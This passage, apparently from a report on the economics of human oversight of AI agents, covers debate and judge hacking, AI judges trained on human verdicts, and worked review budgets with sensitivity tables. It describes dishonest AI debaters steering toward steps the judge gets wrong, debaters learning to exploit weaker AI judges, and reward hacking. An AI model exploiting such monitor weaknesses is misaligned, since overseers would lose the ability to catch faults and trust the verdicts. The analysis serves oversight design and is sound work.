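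A dishonest debater can also choose where to attack. If a judge would be wrong about 5% of 10,000 steps, the wrong side could win on 500 of them. A debater that has learned the judge's weaknesses will steer toward one of those steps, so the judge's 95% average accuracy gives little protection. Researchers call this judge hacking. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern average cases, because their debaters had to defend assigned statements and couldn't search for the most misleading one.

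Another reply is to require conclusions that hold even if some answers are wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes 2026 work on computations that still give the right result when a small fraction of the human answers are corrupted. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) also removes the second debater. A single AI system proves its result to a verifier, which asks a person only a small share of the computation's questions. These methods handle scattered errors well, but a misconception that affects a fifth of the answers may be more than they can tolerate. A person has to estimate that share before anyone can rely on the guarantee.

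A varied panel of judges may catch mistakes that similar judges would share. Carro and colleagues gave panels of AI judges a mix of true and false background beliefs. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58% to 64% when the members were different models with different personas. Accuracy fell from 51% to 48% in panels of seven copies of one model, though that drop could be chance. Enlarging the panels from three to seven brought no reliable improvement. The equivalent for human judges would be recruiting people with different training, which costs more than asking the same pool again but is more likely to expose a common error.

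### Training an AI judge on human judgments

Training an AI system can take far more verdicts than people could supply, even at nine minutes each. Michael and colleagues therefore propose having skilled people judge a limited number of debates, training an AI judge on their decisions, and using its verdicts to reward the debaters. People would continue to judge debates on new subjects and between stronger debaters, so that the AI judge stays accurate.

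Suppose a developer pays experts $120 an hour for 10,000 careful judgments that take half an hour each, for a total of $600,000. If the AI judge then gives a million verdicts, the human labor costs 60 cents per verdict, compared with $3.70 for each of Khan and colleagues' judgments at $24 an hour. Below about 160,000 verdicts, paying people to judge every debate at that $3.70 rate would be cheaper.

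The same $600,000 would buy about 160,000 quick judgments. Whether those are a better purchase than slower ones depends on the kind of mistakes people make. Training on many examples tends to average out random errors, much as voting does, so quick judgments are good value if their errors are random. But if people share a misconception, an AI judge trained on their judgments will learn it and repeat it across its verdicts. In that case the money should go to slower judgments, experts and trusted answers. McAleese and colleagues similarly warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones that make training worse.

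A small experiment by Khan and colleagues supports spending on trusted answers. They trained GPT-3.5, a weak model even then, on 569 examples from Michael and colleagues' debates. Training on the correct answers made it a better judge, while training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning made it a worse one. If this holds for current models, paying judges to explain their reasoning is a poor way to train an AI judge. The experiment used known correct answers, so it doesn't show how well training on human verdicts alone would work.

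Whether AI judges benefit from debate depends on the model. In Carro and colleagues' tests without planted beliefs, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Both models probably knew many of the answers already, so the test is weak evidence about questions that are new to the judge. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That paper (2026) describes developers' choice as one between human labels, which are expensive, and machine labels, which can be brittle or exploitable.

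Results from training with debate are encouraging but incomplete. Carro and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues (2026), who found that training with debate reduced reward hacking, where a model earns its reward without doing what its developers wanted, compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. They also cite Wells and colleagues (2026), who found that training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. People therefore have to judge a new sample of debates each time the debaters improve, including debates the AI judge decided with confidence. They need enough time and trusted evidence to notice when the debaters have fooled the AI judge.

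## A worked oversight budget for a large AI deployment

Random sampling, risk-ranked review, critique and debate all draw on the same limited supply of human hours, so it helps to compare them within one budget. Suppose a company's AI agents complete 1,000,000 tasks a day, such as answering customers, changing software or issuing refunds. The other assumptions are:

- A check takes 10 minutes.
- An hour of checking costs $60, including benefits and breaks but not training, so each check costs $10.
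- A reviewer does 6 hours of checking a day, or 36 checks.
- One task in 10,000 has a serious fault, which makes 100 faults a day.
- Reviewers catch 70% of the faults in the tasks they examine.
- False alarms cost nothing to resolve.

These are plausible round numbers, not measurements from a real company. The last row of the table also assumes that an AI system ranks tasks by risk and that the 1% it ranks riskiest contain 80 of the 100 faults.

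| What people check | Checks a day | Reviewers on duty | Daily cost | Faults caught | Cost per caught fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000,000 | 27,800 | $10 million | 70 | $143,000 |
| A random 1% | 10,000 | 278 | $100,000 | 0.7 | $143,000 |
| The riskiest 1% | 10,000 | 278 | $100,000 | 56 | $1,800 |

If a serious fault does $10,000 of damage, checking everything costs $10 million a day and prevents $700,000 of damage. The random sample costs $100,000 and prevents $7,000. Only risk-ranked review pays for itself, preventing $560,000 of damage for the same $100,000.

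The deployment would need more reviewers on its payroll than the table suggests, because agents also work at weekends. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents' public work on GitHub, found that six agents together submitted only 2.3% fewer pull requests on weekend days than on weekdays between May and October 2026. If each reviewer works 230 days a year, keeping 27,800 on duty every day takes about 44,000 people.

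The random sample probably catches even fewer serious faults than the table shows, because people tend to miss what they rarely see. A reviewer doing 36 random checks a day would meet a serious fault about once every 278 working days, compared with about once every three and a half days for a reviewer of the riskiest 1%. If detection in the random sample fell to 40%, each caught fault would cost $250,000.

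Ranking a million tasks also costs money. The best available figure for the price of AI scoring is a few dollars per 100 calls. It comes from *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), in which Salesforce researchers tested whether AI models could score recordings of a customer-support voice agent. At 3 cents a task, scoring everything would add $30,000 a day and raise the cost per caught fault to about $2,300.

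The budget also assumes a very good ranking. In the Swedish mammography trial, the women with the highest risk score made up about 7% of those screened and had 85% of the cancers that radiologists found. With a ranking of that quality, reviewers would need to make 72,000 checks a day to cover 85 of the 100 faults. They would catch about 60 of them at $12,000 each, still far cheaper than random checking. An AI system's faults could be easier to rank than tumors, because software can examine every step an agent took, or harder, because faults come in many more forms.

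### The price of knowing what the ranking misses

Risk-ranked review leaves 44 faults a day uncaught. Reviewers miss 24 of these in the tasks they check, and the other 20 are in the 990,000 tasks that nobody checks. The company can directly count only the faults it catches.

Suppose the company wants to show that fewer than 1 in 50,000 unflagged tasks is faulty. By the 3/*q* rule, that takes about 150,000 random checks that find no faults, at a cost of $1.5 million. Since reviewers catch only 70% of faults, the company would need about 214,000 checks, costing $2.1 million. Spread over three months, this would add about $24,000 a day to the $100,000 budget.

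The ranking in this example would almost certainly fail that test. It leaves 20 faults in 990,000 tasks, or 1 in 49,500, so 214,000 checks would find about three faults on average and would find none only 5% of the time. A ranking would have an 80% chance of passing only if it left just one or two faults a day outside the top 1%. A company that only wants to know whether its ranking captures about 80% of faults should instead estimate the number missed. But estimating that number to within 50% would take about 1.1 million checks and cost $11 million, more than the company would spend on ranked review in three months.

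Planting faults is much cheaper. With 100 realistic planted faults, the company can measure the ranking's performance on that kind of fault to within about 8 percentage points. If each fault takes an expert an hour to write, at $120 an hour, the test costs $12,000. But people can plant only the faults they think of, so it is still worth checking a modest random sample of unflagged tasks for others.

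Sayyad and colleagues planted six kinds of damage in recordings and compared the scores of an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with those of three trained human raters. When the sound was badly clipped (distorted by cutting off its loudest parts), the human raters lowered their audio-clarity score on all eight recordings, while the AI judge lowered its score on none. The AI judge did lower its scores for natural speech and overall fidelity on four of the eight. A company that used only the AI judge's audio-clarity score to decide which calls people should review would have missed the fault in all eight. Sayyad and colleagues suggest adding a clipping detector, which costs almost nothing to run.

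A ranking also needs to be retested whenever the model behind it changes. When Sayyad and colleagues switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, it ordered the recordings about as well as the older model but scored audio clarity 1.5 points lower than people did on a five-point scale. If the company had been sending reviewers every call that scored below 4, the switch could have given them more calls than they could check. Sending them the lowest-scoring 1% avoids this problem, because only the order matters.

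### Changing one input at a time

The next table varies the risk-ranked budget one assumption at a time. Where possible, the values come from occupations that researchers or employers have measured. Random checking costs 80 times as much per caught fault as risk-ranked checking in every row except the one that changes the ranking.

| Input | New value | Basis | Daily cost | Faults caught | Cost per caught fault |
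|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $100,000 | 56 | $1,800 |
| Time per check | 19 seconds | Content moderators in India | $3,200 | 56 | $57 |
| Time per check | 7 minutes | Voice-agent calls, Sayyad and colleagues | $70,000 | 56 | $1,250 |
| Time per check | 2.5 hours | 1,000 lines of code at 400 lines an hour | $1.5 million | 56 | $26,800 |
| Cost of an hour | $24 | US quality control inspectors | $40,000 | 56 | $710 |
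| Cost of an hour | $120 | Expert rate | $200,000 | 56 | $3,600 |
| Fault rate | 1 in 1,000 | Illustrative | $100,000 | 560 | $180 |
| Fault rate | 1 in 100,000 | Illustrative | $100,000 | 5.6 | $17,900 |
| Detection | 50% | Inspection with liquid penetrant | $100,000 | 40 | $2,500 |
| Detection | 80% | Typical industrial inspection | $100,000 | 64 | $1,600 |
| Ranking | Top 1% holds half the faults | Illustrative | $100,000 | 35 | $2,900 |
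| Turnover | Four weeks' training, leaves after six months | Illustrative | $118,000 | 56 | $2,100 |
| Second opinion | On every flagged task | Independent reviewers | $200,000 | 73 | $2,700 |

**Time per check** matters a great deal, and the figures from other occupations transfer poorly. The 19-second row is unrealistic because nobody would catch 70% of serious faults in an agent's work at that speed. The 7-minute figure is the midpoint of Sayyad and colleagues' estimate that a trained rater needs 6 to 8 minutes to score a 5-minute call. But those raters were scoring speech and sound on eight scales and did not have to check whether the agent had given the right refund. Even 10 minutes may be too short for long tasks, because agents now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day, and a reviewer may need hours to judge it.

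How fast reviewers should work depends on how the company chooses which tasks to check. Suppose that halving review time to 5 minutes per task lowers detection from 70% to 50%, and the company uses the time saved to check twice as many tasks. If it picks tasks at random, reviewers catch one fault a day instead of 0.7. With ranked review, the second 1% of tasks contains few faults. If the top 2% contain 86 faults, reviewers catch 43 at the faster pace, compared with 56 if they check only the top 1% at the slower pace. A company with a good ranking should therefore give reviewers more time on each task before it asks them to check more tasks.

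**The fault rate** is the input that companies are least likely to know, and it depends heavily on what counts as a fault. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. Some of those customers' requests were presumably harmless. But if even 1% of tasks broke a company's rules, checking tasks at random, without ranking them, would find a violation for every $1,430 spent. The same company might also have a fault that costs customers money but occurs in only one task in 100,000, and one budget can't work well for finding both.

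**Detection** seems to matter less than time or the fault rate, but only because its plausible range is narrower. It is also hard to define when reviewers don't share a standard. In Sayyad and colleagues' study, human raters' scores for undamaged calls correlated at no more than 0.27 on any of the eight scales, although most calls were good and left little to disagree about. An employer has to define a fault before it can say that reviewers catch 70% of them.

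Turnover adds only 18% to the cost, but it makes hiring much harder. Filling 278 posts with people who leave after six months takes 556 recruits a year, and filling 27,800 takes more than 55,000. The cost would be much higher for specialists who need three months' training.

Second opinions catch 17 more faults for another $100,000, or about $6,000 each, if the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If the second reviewer catches only half as many of the first reviewer's misses, the cost per fault doubles to about $12,000. That is still far less than the roughly $700,000 per fault caught by random checks of unflagged tasks.

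False alarms add little to this budget, but only because reviewers concentrate on the tasks most likely to contain faults. If reviewers flag 2% of sound tasks as faulty, and these false alarms each take $60 of a senior colleague's time, they add about $210 per caught fault under ranked review and more than $17,000 under random checking.

The inputs multiply, so several moderately bad ones together can make review hard to justify. Suppose a check takes 20 minutes, an hour of review costs $120, one task in 100,000 has a fault, a check catches a fault half the time, and the top-ranked 1% of tasks contains only half the faults. Checking that 1% then costs $160,000 per fault caught, more than random checking cost at the start. A company should measure its fault rate and the quality of its ranking before it debates wages.

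### Which term each proposal changes

Most proposals for cheaper oversight change one part of the cost formula. The sizes of the improvements below are illustrative.

| Proposal | What it changes | Assumed improvement | Daily cost | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for searching and summarizing agents' logs | Time per check | 10 minutes to 5 | $50,000 | 56 |
| AI critiques that point out possible faults | Detection rate | 70% to 85% | $100,000 | 68 |
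| A better risk score | Fault rate among checked tasks | Top 1% holds 90% of faults | $100,000 | 63 |
| Debate that asks a person about one disputed step | Human time per task | 10 minutes to 2 | $20,000 | 56 |

The most valuable of these improvements depends on how much damage a fault does. If each fault does $10,000 of damage, better detection is worth $120,000 a day, the single disputed question $80,000, the better ranking $70,000 and the faster check $50,000. If each fault does $2,000 of damage, better detection is worth only $24,000 a day, and saving time becomes more valuable than catching more faults.

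The evidence for these improvements varies in strength. In one experiment, AI critiques raised the number of bugs people reported in short programs, but the reviewers caught no more bugs than the AI critic did alone. The debate row rests mainly on theory and assumes that the opposing AI system always finds the faulty step. A summary can save time by leaving out the detail that would expose a fault, so an employer that introduces summaries should plant faults to check that reviewers still catch them.

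If a better AI model makes a tenth as many serious faults, the daily damage at $10,000 a fault falls from $1 million to $100,000. Catching a fault through ranked review then costs $17,900, more than the damage it prevents, so the company would lose money on that review. It would be right to cut back on checking if it had good evidence that the fault rate had fallen. But if each check has a 70% chance of detecting a fault, ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 429,000 checks that find no faults, which would cost $4.3 million.

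Replacing human checks with AI ones saves the most, but the saving is easy to exaggerate. Sayyad and colleagues calculate that three people need about 35 hours to score 100 calls, which would cost $2,100 at $60 an hour. They say the AI alternative is about a hundred times cheaper, even with people spot-checking 10% of calls and still scoring every call on the two least reliable scales, though they describe this figure as a directional internal estimate. But if the same three raters check a tenth of the calls, that alone takes 3.5 hours and costs $210, so the saving can't be more than tenfold. A tenfold saving would still let a company check far more calls, which Sayyad and colleagues consider more important than the money.

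### Limits on reviewers' workload

Checks will stay at 10 minutes only if the company protects that time. If its agents produce more flagged tasks and it hires no more reviewers, managers can handle the extra volume by letting each check get shorter.

To prevent this, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) recommends that an organization limit each reviewer's work to what they can sustainably handle in a given period, with a separate limit for each level of risk. When work exceeds a limit, the organization would have to slow its agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Gradient Institute, a research organization, wrote the report for the Australian government, and it appeared in August 2026 under the name of the country's AI Safety Institute.

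The report is advisory and gives no figure for a sustainable load, so each organization has to find its own. It suggests tracking measures such as approvals per hour, time per item, the age of the queue, how often reviewers overrule the AI, and how many planted errors they catch. Of these, only the number of planted errors caught measures detection directly.

The worked budget limits each reviewer to 36 checks a day. Giving each of the 278 reviewers one planted fault a day costs about $2,800 a day in reviewing time. One day's results would be enough to estimate the team's detection rate to within about 5 percentage points. Estimating an individual reviewer's rate to within 10 points would take about 80 working days.

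Reid and colleagues also suggest a test of whether workload is the problem. Experts judge a set of past cases with as much time as they need, and the organization compares their verdicts with what reviewers catch under normal pressure. If reviewers catch 90% of the faults when unhurried and 60% in ordinary work, more time would help. If they catch 60% either way, the organization needs better training or different people.

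Demand can rise much faster than a company can hire. Claude Code submitted about 1.6 million public pull requests in one week in late October 2026, according to Amplifying's *Agent Trends*. That is about 2.4 times its weekly average from May through October. A review team facing the same surge would have to cut a 10-minute check to about 4 minutes or leave more than half of the work unread. A large team can absorb random ups and downs because they partly cancel out, but it can't absorb a surge that affects every task at once. Of the three responses, only pausing agents fully works on the same day, and it should be possible without forcing a manager to choose between safety and that week's sales.

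Public code gives some idea of what happens without such limits. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* reports that 54.5% of 268 agent pull requests merged into established projects in July and August 2026 had no human reviewer on GitHub. The sample is small, and someone may have read the code elsewhere, but review coverage was far from complete.

To keep reviewers within their limits, Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and send people the high-impact, irreversible or unfamiliar ones. A risk score for sorting these actions should combine the probability of a fault with the damage it would do. A reply with a 1% chance of a $100 mistake has an expected loss of $1, so a $10 check isn't worthwhile. A payment with a 0.1% chance of a $50,000 mistake has an expected loss of $50, so a check that catches 70% of mistakes saves $35 on average.

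### Compared with the value of the work

Whether a $10 check is expensive depends on what the task is worth. If an agent does work that would take a person an hour at $60, checking every task costs a sixth as much as the labor the agent replaces. A person could handle a 5-minute customer call for $5, but checking an agent's call by Sayyad and colleagues' method costs $6 to $8, so an employer who wanted a person to check every such call would spend less by having people answer them.

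Salesforce's AI agents and features handled 7.2 billion tasks in the three months to the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). That is about 78 million a day. At 10 minutes each, checking every task would take 2.2 million reviewers and cost $783 million a day. Checking 1% would take about 21,700 reviewers.

Checking even 1% of tasks could cost as much as the seller earns. *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4 billion tasks for the previous quarter and annual recurring revenue of more than $1.5 billion for Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform. That comes to about 9 cents of revenue per task, while checking 1% of tasks at $10 each costs an average of 10 cents per task. The comparison is rough because the task count covers more than one product and customers presumably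 get more value from the work than they pay for it. Many of the tasks are probably also tiny. If each check took 10 seconds, a 1% sample would cost less than 2% of the revenue.

Oversight looks more affordable for companies that build frontier AI. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion on computing and $3.15 billion on personnel, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Checking all million daily tasks for six months would cost $1.8 billion, or 11% of that revenue and 20% of the computing bill. Ranked review of 1% of the tasks would cost $18 million, or about 0.1% of revenue. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to a leaked financial statement described in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors), and checking every task for a full year would cost about 11% of that.

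These percentages describe a hypothetical deployment of a million tasks a day, and Anthropic's models almost certainly handle far more. They also compare the cost with one company's accounts, although the customers who use the agents would pay for much of the checking. Still, they show that an AI company could afford serious ranked review of its most important uses. Finding enough reviewers is harder. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, Nolan reports, which is less than a fifth of the 27,800 reviewers who would need to be on duty for complete checking. Anthropic has also warned investors that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of autonomous systems, according to Franzen.

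### Faults too harmful to find afterward

The budget so far treats every fault as something a company can find, pay for and fix. But a reviewer who finds a fault the next morning is too late if it has already wiped out a hospital's records or helped someone make a weapon. Checking a random 1% of tasks before they take effect would be only slightly better, because it would miss 99% of these faults.

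Sampling also cannot show that such faults are rare enough. To rule out a rate of one in every 100 million tasks, or about one every 100 days, reviewers who never miss a fault would have to check 300 million tasks and find none, at a cost of $3 billion. Sampling is still useful for finding milder faults with the same cause, such as an agent deleting a test database after misreading its instructions.

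A better approach is to restrict which tasks can do that much harm and have people check all of those before the agent acts. If permissions confine dangerous actions to 0.1% of tasks, 167 reviewers can check them for $60,000 a day, with two people each spending 30 minutes on every dangerous task. That is less than the ranked review costs. The reviewers need the power to refuse or stop an action, and the agent has to wait for them, so this works only where a delay of an hour or two is acceptable.

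If each of two reviewers catches 70% of catastrophic faults and their mistakes are independent, the pair catches 91%, and one fault still gets through about every three years. If their mistakes overlap and the pair catches only 80%, one gets through about every 16 months. Human checking can't be the main protection against a fault that must never happen, so the company also has to limit the damage, for example by capping payments, keeping backups that agents can't alter, or denying agents some abilities.

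Comparing the cost of checking with the company's own losses also gives too small a budget here. A company worth $1 billion can't pay for $10 billion of harm, so it has little financial reason to prevent the other $9 billion. Insurance may not cover the rest. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe, and Franzen reports its warning that a severe enough incident could exceed what the whole insurance industry can pay. For these faults, someone other than the company has to set the minimum level of protection, because the company's own cost-benefit calculation will give too low a figure even if every number in it is right.
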